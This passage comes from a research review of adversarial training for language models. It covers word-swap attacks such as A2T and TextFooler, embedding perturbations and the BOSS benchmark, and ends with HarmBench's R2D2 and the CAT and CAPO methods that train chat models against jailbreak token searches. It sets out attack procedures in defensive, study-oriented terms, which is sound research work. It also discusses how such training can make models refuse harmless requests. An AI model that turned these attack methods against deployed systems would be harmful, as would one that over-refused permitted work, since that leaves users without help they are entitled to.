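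The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors first wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each stage, the researchers added all the attacks so far to the original training data, removed an equal number of ordinary excerpts, and trained a new classifier. By the end, attacks made up about 11% of the training data.

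The baseline and the final classifier each missed two injuries on 100,033 new excerpts from the original sources, 2,447 of which contained injuries. Both also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, because the researchers had set a very cautious threshold. Training on the attacks therefore did no visible harm in-distribution, but the baseline missed so few injuries that the test could hardly have revealed an improvement.

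Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the baseline, averaging 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 minutes instead of 20 without it. The final classifier's failures also seemed milder, more often implying an injury than describing one, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they could still find direct descriptions of injury that the final classifier accepted.

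These attacks resembled the ones in the training data, so the classifier may have improved partly by learning to recognise the contractors' habits. Ziegler and colleagues took their ordinary test excerpts only from the same fan-fiction archive and story generator, so their results do not show whether the final classifier would do better than the baseline on news reports or medical notes.

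## 2021 to 2023: swapping words or moving embeddings, tested on another site's reviews

A program can swap words with far less effort than people need to write new attacks. Two research groups trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews altered this way and tested them on Yelp reviews. The groups disagree about whether word swaps help, and the second group found that perturbing embeddings worked better.

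### How A2T attacks a review

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a word-substitution attack cheap enough to use during training. They call the method A2T, for "Attacking to Training". It alters a review as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, and rank the words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding. Changing a word with a large gradient is likely to affect the prediction.
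2. Take the top-ranked word and find its 20 nearest neighbours among "counter-fitted" embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech or have a cosine similarity to the original word below 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
4. Discard any altered review whose similarity to the original is below 0.9, according to DistilBERT, a small model trained to rate how alike two texts are.
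5. Keep the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and go on to the next word. Stop when the model errs, when 10% of the words have changed, or after 200 queries to the model.

TextFooler, an older attack, ranks words by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the model, which can mean hundreds of runs for a long review. It took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 5,988 for A2T.

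Training starts with one ordinary pass through the data, followed by three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, the program attacks training examples in random order until its successful attacks equal 20% of the dataset in number. It adds the altered examples to the ordinary ones, keeping their original labels, and trains on both with equal weight. When Yoo and Qi varied the share from zero to 100% on IMDB, 20% gave the most robust model.

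### When a swap changes the right answer

Yoo and Qi also tried a variant, A2T-MLM, that takes its replacements from a masked language model. BERT generates 20 candidates to replace the original word, and the variant no longer requires the replacement to be similar to the original. The resulting sentences are usually grammatical, but their meaning can change, since "gripping" and "tedious" fit equally well into "The plot is ___". If the program replaces "gripping" with "tedious" in a positive review and keeps the label, the classifier learns to associate "tedious" with positive reviews.

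As with questions written by people, wrong labels often cause a model's correct answer to count as a successful attack. This may explain why, on IMDB, A2T succeeded less often against RoBERTa than against BERT (34.3% of attacks compared with 42.9%), but A2T-MLM succeeded more often (81.5% compared with 76.6%). Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa was more often right about reviews whose labels had become wrong.

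Tests with human readers confirm that masked-model swaps often change a review's label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They agreed with the dataset's label for 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 85.9% of those altered by TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted embeddings. Agreement was 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE, which both use masked models, while guessing would give about 50%.

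Other estimates are harsher, partly because they use stricter standards. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate in *BERT is Robust!* that 96% to 99% of successful attacks include at least one swap that changes the meaning, although this often doesn't change the sentiment. BAE did worst in their study too, even though it requires the whole text to stay very similar, so a filter like the one in step 4 is not enough. In *TCAB* (2022), only 52.4% of attacked IMDB reviews kept their label, but that count treats a neutral rating as a lost label and includes attacks that alter spelling. One attack in its collection replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

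A2T should produce fewer wrong labels than any of these attacks because it sets tighter limits on word similarity. TextFooler accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.5.

### Six gains out of eight

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets and tested each model, without further training, on a related dataset from another source. MR contains the short Rotten Tomatoes snippets. All figures are accuracies, and the last column gives the change on the dataset used for training.

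| Model, trained on → tested on | Standard | A2T | A2T-MLM | In-distribution change (A2T / A2T-MLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB → Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 | +0.52 / −0.92 |
| BERT, MR → Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 | +0.21 / −1.60 |
| BERT, Yelp → IMDB | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 | +0.34 / −0.49 |
| BERT, SNLI → MNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 | −0.13 / −2.42 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB → Yelp | 94.09 | 94.41 | 94.48 | +0.31 / −0.55 |
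| RoBERTa, MR → Yelp | 93.42 | 93.45 | 92.93 | +0.51 / −1.03 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp → IMDB | 91.94 | 91.86 | 90.44 | +0.19 / −0.42 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI → MNLI | 77.66 | 77.88 | 74.82 | −0.40 / −3.00 |

A2T improved six of the eight scores under distribution shift, but the average change was +0.01 points because BERT lost 2.15 points when trained on MR and tested on Yelp. Without that case, the average is +0.32. The standard model's score in that case may have been high by chance, since models trained with two non-adversarial ways of adding data, one of which translates reviews into German and back, also scored about a point below it.

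There is little sign of effective robustness. BERT trained on IMDB with A2T gained more on IMDB than on Yelp. The models trained on SNLI are a partial exception, because they gained slightly on MNLI while losing slightly on SNLI.

A2T-MLM had a clearer effect, lowering all eight in-distribution scores and seven of the eight shifted ones, by averages of 1.3 and 2.1 points respectively. Wrong labels would explain both losses, and why A2T, which uses the same search with better synonyms, mostly avoided them.

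### Adding embedding perturbations to the comparison

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues compared word swaps with embedding perturbations in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022). They trained BERT on IMDB or MR and tested it on Yelp. One embedding method, PGD-AT, uses three steps of projected gradient descent and trains on both the original and the perturbed review. The other, LDS (local distribution smoothness), is a form of virtual adversarial training.

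The difference is clear in a model with a single weight θ that predicts y as θx. For a perturbation δ, LDS adds the penalty (θδ)² to the ordinary squared error. This penalty pulls θ towards zero whatever the correct answers are. PGD-AT instead adds the squared error at x + δ, which depends on the correct answer y.

The table also includes training on swaps from BERT-Attack and on back-translated reviews. The last column is the share of attacks that succeeded against the IMDB model, averaged over the word-substitution attacks TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO.

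| Training method | IMDB | IMDB → Yelp | MR | MR → Yelp | Attack success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 63.8 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 41.6 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 59.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 49.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 52.6 |
| LDS | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 71.4 |
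| PGD-AT | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 66.2 |

PGD-AT raised all four accuracies. The model trained on IMDB gained 0.87 points on Yelp and 0.31 on IMDB, and the larger gain on Yelp may indicate some effective robustness. The model trained on MR gained slightly less on Yelp than on MR. These gains are of the same order as those Yi and colleagues found when they trained BERT on one film-review dataset and tested it on another.

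All three kinds of word swap lowered accuracy in every test, most of all when models trained on MR were tested on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues blame swaps that change the meaning of a text but keep its old label. Short snippets may be especially vulnerable because changing one word can reverse the whole opinion, while a long review usually states its opinion more than once.

Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because LDS swaps no words and still lost 5.26 points on Yelp after training on MR. It gained 1.22 points on MR itself, so anyone choosing by MR score would have picked it over standard fine-tuning. After training on IMDB, it lost slightly on IMDB and gained on Yelp. A penalty that favors stable predictions, right or wrong, could plausibly do more damage when there are only 8,500 short training examples, but nobody has tested this.

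### Why the two papers disagree about A2T

Both papers report that A2T hurts BERT when the model is trained on MR and tested on Yelp, and that A2T-MLM hurts BERT on every dataset the papers share. Their other results for A2T conflict.

| BERT, standard → A2T | Yoo and Qi | Altinisik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on IMDB | 93.97 → 94.49 | 93.49 → 92.59 |
| Accuracy on Yelp, trained on IMDB | 92.13 → 92.50 | 91.24 → 89.97 |
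| Accuracy on MR | 85.40 → 85.61 | 85.27 → 83.58 |
| Accuracy on Yelp, trained on MR | 90.60 → 88.45 | 87.06 → 83.62 |
| TextFooler success on IMDB | 85.0 → 66.0 | 80.6 → 86.5 |

Model size is an unlikely cause. Altinisik and colleagues say in their limitations section that they used "BERT-small", which might have less capacity to learn difficult examples. But their standard model scored within half a point of Yoo and Qi's on both IMDB and MR, which would be surprising for a much smaller network.

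Random variation probably explains part of the conflict. Yoo and Qi ran each model with three seeds but don't report the spread between them, and Altinisik and colleagues don't say how many runs they made. The two papers' standard models, both trained on MR, differ by 3.5 points on Yelp, which is more than the loss Yoo and Qi attribute to A2T. MR's test set has about 1,000 snippets, so Yoo and Qi's gain there is two more correct answers. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews, so a swing from +0.52 to −0.90 is too large to come from the choice of test reviews, though different seeds could produce it.

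The training schedule may also matter. Yoo and Qi trained the classifier on ordinary data for one pass before attacking it. Altinisik and colleagues say they used the settings from the original papers and trained for four passes, but they don't say whether the first pass was free of attacks. They probably did not attack far more reviews than Yoo and Qi, because at their reported six seconds per adversarial example, their A2T run on IMDB had time for about 15,000, roughly what a 20% share would require. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) found that loss on attacked test examples rises as adversarial training continues, which they attribute to the model memorising the attacks. An extra adversarial pass could therefore do harm, although they measured this on attacked text, not on reviews from a new site.

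A third set of experiments, in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), supports Yoo and Qi on in-distribution accuracy. The paper uses a stricter filter for word swaps because TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing". Graduate students labelled 96% of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals. Averaged over three runs, BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose from 93.4% to 94.2% with the strongest word-swap training and to 93.9% with FreeLB. Adding randomly chosen swaps gave between 93.5% and 93.8%, so part of the gain doesn't depend on choosing swaps that fool the model. On SST-2, the same word-swap training lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and FreeLB raised it by 0.6.

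Word swaps that preserve the label evidently don't have to reduce ordinary accuracy. But none of these models was tested on reviews from another site, so the conflicting results on Yelp remain unresolved. A2T probably has only a small effect on Yelp when the training reviews are long, and that effect could be positive or negative.

### What the neurons show

Altinisik and colleagues also examined their models' neurons for evidence that embedding perturbations improve what BERT learns. They retrained BERT to label words by part of speech, found the five neurons most associated with each label, and listed the words that activated those neurons most strongly. If the neurons for adjectives respond mainly to adjectives, they have become specialized for that part of speech.

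For adjectives, 2 of the 15 listed words were correct with standard training and 6 of 10 with PGD-AT. Across the eight reported labels, the share of correct words rose from 46% with standard training to 66% with PGD-AT, but it fell for adverbs and for past-tense verbs, the latter from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5. Predicting the labels from only the ten top-ranked neurons gave scores of 38.6% for LDS, 35.3% for PGD-AT and 34.2% for standard training.

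This is weak evidence about distribution shift, because the counts are tiny and part-of-speech labelling is a different task from judging reviews. LDS, the method that scored best with ten neurons, was also the embedding method that failed when it moved from MR to Yelp. The perturbations seem to reorganise some neurons, but the analysis doesn't connect that change to accuracy on another site.

### Resisting swaps and handling new reviews

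Robustness to word swaps can fall as accuracy on unfamiliar reviews rises. Among the models that Altinisik and colleagues trained on IMDB, those trained with the two embedding methods were the most accurate on Yelp, but attacks also succeeded most often against them, on average. PGD-AT raised TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T-MLM lowered it to 65.3% but gave the worst accuracy on Yelp.

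Robustness to attacks and accuracy on another site's reviews can improve together. Back-translation made the IMDB model much harder to attack and slightly raised its accuracy on Yelp. PGD-AT also lowered the success of two of the four attacks on the IMDB model, A2T and BAE. Embedding training doesn't always make TextFooler more effective. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) reports that FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB, raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 5.8% to 45.3%. The perturbation budget may explain the difference, since the PGD-AT experiments used an ℓ2 limit of 0.003, at least 50 times smaller than FreeLB's usual settings.

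The 2024 paper also offers a reason why ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack don't always improve together. Perturbations of BERT's first layer tend to stay close to the representations of real text, so they act like extra training data and improve accuracy. Perturbations of its last layer tend to fall farther away, and training on them improves resistance to attack. Perturbing only the last layer raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks on IMDB to 77.9% and left ordinary accuracy at 92.2%. But the researchers froze all the earlier layers, which by itself would limit any change in ordinary accuracy. They also did not test the classifiers on reviews from another source.

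Yelp is also a fairly easy test. Yoo and Qi's standard BERT, when trained on IMDB, scored less than 2 points lower on Yelp than on IMDB. When trained on MR, it scored higher on Yelp than on MR. A model trained on Yelp reached 96.34%, so any method could add at most about 4 points to the IMDB-trained model's Yelp score and 6 to the MR-trained model's. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 20 language models in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* and concluded that some out-of-domain tests are poor measures of robustness.

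## From 2023: harder distribution-shift benchmarks

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that the distribution shifts in earlier work are commonly too mild to show how robust a model is. They built a harder benchmark, BOSS, and tested FreeLB on it. FreeLB did better than the other methods they tried, but its gains over standard fine-tuning were uneven.

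### Why the earlier tests were easy

Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, to measure how close datasets are in meaning. SST and IMDb, both sets of film reviews, were close. When Yi and colleagues trained models on one and tested them on the other, the texts differed in length but expressed much the same opinions about the same things.

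Other common tests had similar problems. Yuan and colleagues left out MNLI's mismatched genres because they were too similar to the matched ones. This fits the earlier results for FreeLB, SMART and ALUM, where models scored almost the same on both. A T5 model trained on MNLI scored 89.4% on MNLI and 87.3% on SNLI. When trained on SQuAD, it scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 89.0 on a set of similar questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

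In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on data from other sources, with no further training. For sentiment, they trained on SST-2 and tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart, an Indian shopping site. The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 94.7% on these reviews, above the 92.4% scored by human annotators, so a robustness method has little left to improve.

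Across all eight tasks, however, ELECTRA-large's score fell from 89.2 on familiar data to 74.6 on unfamiliar data, while the human score fell only from 87.1 to 80.1. Some of the human scores were provisional, but the difference is large. Ordinary shift was still a problem for these models, but only a small one on the reviews most researchers had used to test adversarial training.

### What BOSS contains

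BOSS covers five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition, and reading comprehension. Each task has one large, varied training set and three test sets. Yuan and colleagues looked for test sets that came from different sources, differed in meaning from the training set, and sharply lowered a standard model's score. For example, they rejected one set of forum posts because a model trained on other toxic comments still labelled more than 80% of them correctly.

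Four of the fifteen test sets are adversarial. DynaSent contains sentences chosen or written to mislead sentiment models, and ANLI and AdvQA contain the human attacks that Nie, Bartolo and their colleagues collected. Yuan and colleagues made the fourth, AdvCivil, by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from Civil Comments, the source of the training data. Three people then removed any example that no longer made sense or matched its label.

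The researchers did not apply their similarity rule to adversarial datasets. AdvQA's passages score 96 out of 100 for similarity to SQuAD's, while NewsQA's news articles score 52. An average over BOSS therefore combines results on ordinary distribution shift with results on familiar text that someone altered, or wrote questions about, to cause errors.

### FreeLB on the fifteen test sets

Yuan and colleagues compared FreeLB with standard fine-tuning. They used DeBERTa, another pretrained transformer, for named-entity recognition and T5 for the other tasks. The figures below come from the first version of their paper.

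| Task | Test set | Standard | FreeLB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent (adversarial) | 47.38 | 47.94 | +0.56 |
| Sentiment | SemEval (tweets) | 49.90 | 47.88 | −2.02 |
| Sentiment | SST (film snippets) | 75.16 | 76.66 | +1.50 |
| Toxic comments | AdvCivil (adversarial) | 57.47 | 63.55 | +6.08 |
| Toxic comments | Implicit Hate (tweets) | 63.77 | 62.22 | −1.55 |
| Toxic comments | ToxiGen (machine-written) | 68.83 | 67.98 | −0.85 |
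| Inference | ANLI (adversarial) | 36.19 | 36.13 | −0.06 |
| Inference | ContractNLI (legal contracts) | 37.06 | 40.94 | +3.88 |
| Inference | WANLI (partly machine-written) | 63.32 | 63.58 | +0.26 |
| Finding names | CoNLL (Reuters news) | 69.10 | 66.66 | −2.44 |
| Finding names | E-NER (legal text) | 48.01 | 50.84 | +2.83 |
| Finding names | WNUT (social media) | 45.45 | 47.77 | +2.32 |
| Reading comprehension | AdvQA (adversarial) | 51.19 | 51.07 | −0.12 |
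| Reading comprehension | NewsQA (CNN) | 63.77 | 65.03 | +1.26 |
| Reading comprehension | SearchQA (quiz questions) | 37.47 | 39.57 | +2.10 |

FreeLB scored higher on nine of the fifteen test sets, and the average change across all fifteen was +0.92 points. AdvCivil alone accounts for 6.08 of the 13.75 points gained in total. Without the four adversarial sets, the average change across the other eleven is +0.66 points.

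These averages depend on a baseline that may be wrong. The standard model's four toxicity scores, including the one on Civil Comments itself, are identical to those of EDA, a method that makes small random edits to the training text. This looks like a copying error. When the paper later compares the same standard model with larger ones, it gives different scores of 50.67 on AdvCivil, 62.29 on Implicit Hate and 65.74 on ToxiGen. With those figures, FreeLB's average gain is 1.67 points on all fifteen sets and 1.08 on the eleven that aren't adversarial. But an appendix repeats the original toxicity scores for a standard model, so the error may be in EDA's row instead.

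The way Yuan and colleagues chose the test sets could slightly favour any alternative to standard fine-tuning. They kept datasets on which a standard model had done badly, then used the same scores as the baseline. If some of those scores were low by chance, another model would tend to do better. The effect can't be large, however, because two other methods scored below the baseline on average. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of the given labels, changed the score by an average of −0.24, and focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight, changed it by −0.44.

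Yuan and colleagues concluded that FreeLB was the most effective of the five methods they tested, but that no method helped consistently within any task. The abstract of their published version also reports no significant improvement over standard fine-tuning. That seems a fair reading, because they give single scores without showing how much results varied across random seeds. An average gain of about a point could still reflect a small real benefit.

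### Three relations between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy

To tell whether FreeLB's gains amount to effective robustness, one has to know how accuracy under shift normally changes as in-distribution accuracy rises. Yuan and colleagues studied this by varying the size of the model, the number of training examples, the length of training and the number of parameters they tuned. They found three patterns:

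- **A rising line.** Accuracy on unfamiliar data rises steadily with accuracy on familiar data. This describes the sentiment and name-finding tasks and two of the three toxicity tests.
- **A bend.** Accuracy under shift rises slowly at first and then much faster, as in reading comprehension. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts specific to the training set before they learn the task more fully.
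- **A V shape.** Accuracy under shift falls and then rises, as in inference between sentences. The suggested reason is that a model of middling ability gets better at a shortcut, such as counting shared words, and a stronger one learns to ignore it.

The shapes are approximate because the researchers removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines. Still, if the line bends, a method can appear to give special protection against distribution shift when it has only made the model slightly better. T5-3B, a larger T5 model with standard fine-tuning, scored 1.24 points higher than the smaller one on SQuAD and 2.63 points higher on NewsQA. At that rate, FreeLB's gain of 0.37 points on SQuAD would predict a gain of about 0.8 on NewsQA, and the actual gain was 1.26. The difference is too small to mean much on its own.

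AdvCivil fits none of the three patterns. The better a model did on Civil Comments, the worse it did on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that work on the original comments and fail on the altered ones. A different balance of labels may be a simpler explanation. T0-3B, which follows instructions without training on the task, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These scores are consistent with T0 labeling nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA labeling nearly every comment harmless, which would mean that about a tenth of Civil Comments and four-fifths of AdvCivil are toxic. Any change that makes a classifier more likely to label a comment toxic would then improve its score on AdvCivil and lower it on Civil Comments.

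FreeLB's largest gain looks like a case of this. Compared with the main baseline, it lost 1.52 points on Civil Comments and gained 6.08 on AdvCivil, a gain of 4.0 points per point lost. T5-3B with standard fine-tuning lost 0.83 and gained 3.28, almost the same ratio. FreeLB therefore moved along the usual line on this test and shows no effective robustness.

The second-largest gain, on ContractNLI, is also doubtful. Without training on the task, T0-3B and T5-3B both scored exactly 46.29%, presumably by giving the same answer every time. Standard fine-tuning and FreeLB both scored lower. Without ContractNLI, FreeLB's average gain on the remaining ten ordinary sets is 0.34 points with the main toxicity baseline and 0.80 with the other. Its average gain on the four training sources other than Civil Comments is 0.36 points.

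FreeLB's lack of improvement on ANLI and AdvQA is more surprising, given Cheng and colleagues' results on misleading tests. SMART and ALUM did better on ANLI, but only after training on ANLI examples. The models in BOSS had no such training, and their 36% accuracy on ANLI is barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Perturbing embeddings may help a model learn from the hard examples in its training data without preparing it for unfamiliar kinds.

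### Other ways to fine-tune

Yang and colleagues tested an alternative to adversarial training for protecting pretrained features, but not adversarial training itself. Fine-tuning usually begins with a new, random final layer, and the large early corrections to that layer can disturb the layers below. To reduce this, they first trained the final layer alone, with the rest frozen, and then trained the whole network. With RoBERTa-base on MNLI, this gave slightly better accuracy under shift than standard fine-tuning. Keeping the lower layers frozen throughout did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar text, although in image models it sometimes helps under large shifts.

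The choice of pretrained model mattered much more. BERT-large and ELECTRA-large are almost the same size, but after standard fine-tuning, BERT-large averaged 65.8 on the unfamiliar data in GLUE-X and ELECTRA-large averaged 74.6. Part of that difference is general quality, since ELECTRA also led by 5.9 points on familiar data. GLUE-X and BOSS use different tests, so their figures can't be compared directly, but a gap of almost 9 points is far larger than any average gain from FreeLB.

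In GLUE-X, models that did better on familiar data mostly did better on unfamiliar data too, but the relation was reversed on the paraphrase task MRPC. Yang and colleagues suspect that MRPC's small test set is responsible.

### Do models that resist attacks also cope with ordinary shift?

Few researchers have fine-tuned a large language model with and without adversarial training and then tested both versions under ordinary distribution shift. It takes far fewer resources to measure how well existing models resist attacks and handle unfamiliar data, then check whether the two are correlated.

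Five of the models tested on BOSS had seen labelled Amazon reviews, in fine-tuning or as examples in the prompt. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in 2022 and gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023.

| Model | DynaSent (adversarial) | SemEval (ordinary shift) |
|---|---|---|
| T5, standard fine-tuning | 47.38 | 49.90 |
| T5-3B, standard fine-tuning | 51.11 | 50.93 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in prompt | 55.19 | 42.66 |
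| text-davinci-003, examples in prompt | 74.88 | 68.88 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, examples in prompt | 77.18 | 65.26 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.88, but this doesn't show that making a model harder to mislead also makes it better at classifying tweets. Yuan and colleagues did not adversarially train any of the five models for this comparison, and the models differ in size, pretraining data and instruction tuning, any of which could raise both scores. When they adversarially trained the first model in the table, its score rose by 0.56 points on DynaSent and fell by 2.02 on SemEval.

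The same problem affects any correlation across finished models, however many are compared. A developer with more data and computing power will usually produce a model that is better at most things, including resisting attacks and handling unfamiliar text. That would produce a positive correlation even if adversarial training had no effect on performance under ordinary shift, or harmed it. A weak correlation wouldn't rule out a benefit, because other differences between the models could hide it.

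It is also hard to know which data is unfamiliar to a large model. Text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned T5 on nine of BOSS's fifteen shifted sets, often by more than 10 points, although it did worse on Amazon reviews. Yuan and colleagues caution that the pretraining data of such models may have included some of the test data. They count only data released after a model's training cut-off as a confirmed shift. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), which compares the two kinds of robustness directly, assumes that its two shifted datasets are unfamiliar to the models.

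That study's samples are also small. It uses 300 reviews from one of the shifted datasets, so an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about ±4.5 points, several times FreeLB's average gain on BOSS. One of its two adversarial benchmarks, PromptRobust, includes paraphrases and changes of style, which are close to what other researchers call ordinary shift. A model that handles rewording well could therefore score highly on both the adversarial and the shifted data for that reason alone.

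*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that includes BOSS among its recommended tests, also describes OODRobustBench, a benchmark for image classifiers. On that benchmark, a model's resistance to attack on familiar pictures predicted its resistance to attack on new ones almost linearly. This result is easy to misread as evidence about accuracy on new pictures that nobody has attacked, which the results of Taori and colleagues showed to be a separate matter.

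Either measurement can also be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues found that the usual attacks on language models are easy to thwart, so a high score may reflect a weak attack. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the datasets used to test question answering under shift differ widely in how well they reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts. A correlation can therefore change with the choice of attack or dataset, even if the models stay the same.

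A direct test would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model with and without adversarial training, using the same data and amount of computation, repeat this with several seeds, and evaluate the results on many shifted test sets. BOSS's evaluation of FreeLB comes closest, but it has neither repeated runs nor equal computation.

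## From 2024: how chat models are trained against attacks

In 2024 several research groups began training chat models adversarially. Unlike FreeLB and A2T, this training aimed to make models refuse harmful requests even when the user disguises the request or adds text designed to defeat the refusal. Because a chat model can write anything, its training has to specify which answers should become more likely and which less likely. The training also has to preserve the model's performance on ordinary requests.

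### A loss with three parts

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful requests and a training method whose loss later researchers adapted. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a safe answer y (usually a short stock refusal), and a harmful answer ŷ. The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely. Researchers call this a targeted attack because it aims at one particular wrong answer, whereas FreeLB's attacker only tries to make the correct answer less likely.

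The model then learns to reduce

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

The first term moves the model toward the refusal, and the second moves it away from the harmful answer. The third trains it to give a helpful answer yᵤ to a harmless request xᵤ from a separate set of utility data. If the attacker works with tokens, x + δ is the request with extra tokens added. This version of the loss is from Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues' *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). *HarmBench* uses a slightly different second term, −log(1 − p(ŷ | x + δ)).

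The invented figures below show why the utility term is necessary. Lower totals are better.

| Model (invented figures) | Refusal, attacked request | Harmful answer, attacked request | Helpful answer, harmless request | Toward + away | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 40% | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 95% | 1% | 40% | −4.55 | −3.64 |
| Refuses everything | 99% | 0.1% | 1% | −6.90 | −2.29 |
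| Refuses everything, more firmly | 99% | 0.0001% | 1% | −13.81 | −9.20 |

With only the toward and away terms, both models that refuse everything beat the one that refuses selectively. With the utility term added, the selective model beats the first of them but still loses to the second, because log p(ŷ) can fall without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues similarly found that the away term tended to dominate training, and the models then generally stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set cut-offs, usually −5 for the away term and 0.5 for the toward term, beyond which further improvement has almost no effect on the total. If the away term in the table stopped at −5, both models that refuse everything would total about −0.4 and the selective model would beat them.

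The away term in *HarmBench* cannot fall below zero, so it avoids this endless reward. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this term but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

Each term can also change how the model handles unrelated inputs. The toward term trains the model to give a stock refusal. If the harmful requests share an incidental feature, such as their grammar, the model may learn to refuse anything with that feature. The away term makes harmful answers less likely without specifying what should replace them. Harmful answers often open in the same agreeable way as helpful ones, so training against them could make the model less likely to begin a helpful answer. The utility term pulls the model toward the style and content of the utility data. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that this may shift the model's predictions on other tasks. The utility term also doesn't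 directly protect the model's behavior on kinds of request missing from the utility data.

### R2D2: attacks in tokens

The training method in *HarmBench* is called R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. Its attacker uses gradients to guide a search over tokens added to the request. Attacking one request from scratch takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), when the target has 7 billion parameters. To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and goes on improving them as the model changes:

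1. Pick eight requests from the pool at random.
2. Run five steps of the search on each, against the current model.
3. Compute the toward and away terms on the attacked requests, and the utility term on conversations from UltraChat, a dataset of machine-written chats.
4. Update the model on the sum of the three terms.
5. After every 50 updates, restart the attacks on 20% of the pool, to keep them varied.

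Each request comes up about once every 22 updates. By then the model's parameters have changed, and the five steps adapt the old attack to them.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an open model, for 500 updates. The same kind of token search then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with more conventional safety training. The improvement was smaller for attacks that work differently from the one used in training.

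### CAT and CAPO: attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with the kind of attack that FreeLB uses on classifiers. Their first method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), works as follows:

1. Take ten gradient steps that change the embeddings of a harmful request so as to make the harmful answer more likely, moving no token's embedding farther than ε.
2. Compute the toward and away terms on the perturbed request.
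3. Compute the utility term on unperturbed UltraChat conversations, with seven harmless examples for every harmful one.
4. Update the model, giving the utility term twice the weight of each of the others.

Only a set of LoRA adapters changes during training. These are small matrices that add a correction to a model's frozen weights.

The budget ε is a fraction of the average length of a token's embedding. It was 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2, and 0.075 for Zephyr. For the two smallest models, the paper gives 0.1 in the main text but 0.3 in its list of settings for CAT.

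Nobody can type a perturbed embedding, so this training is useful only if the resistance carries over to real text, and it largely did. Under the token search, Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 70% of 40 test requests before CAT and 5% afterwards.

Their second method, CAPO, adapts preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. It minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

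h = log[ p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log[ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

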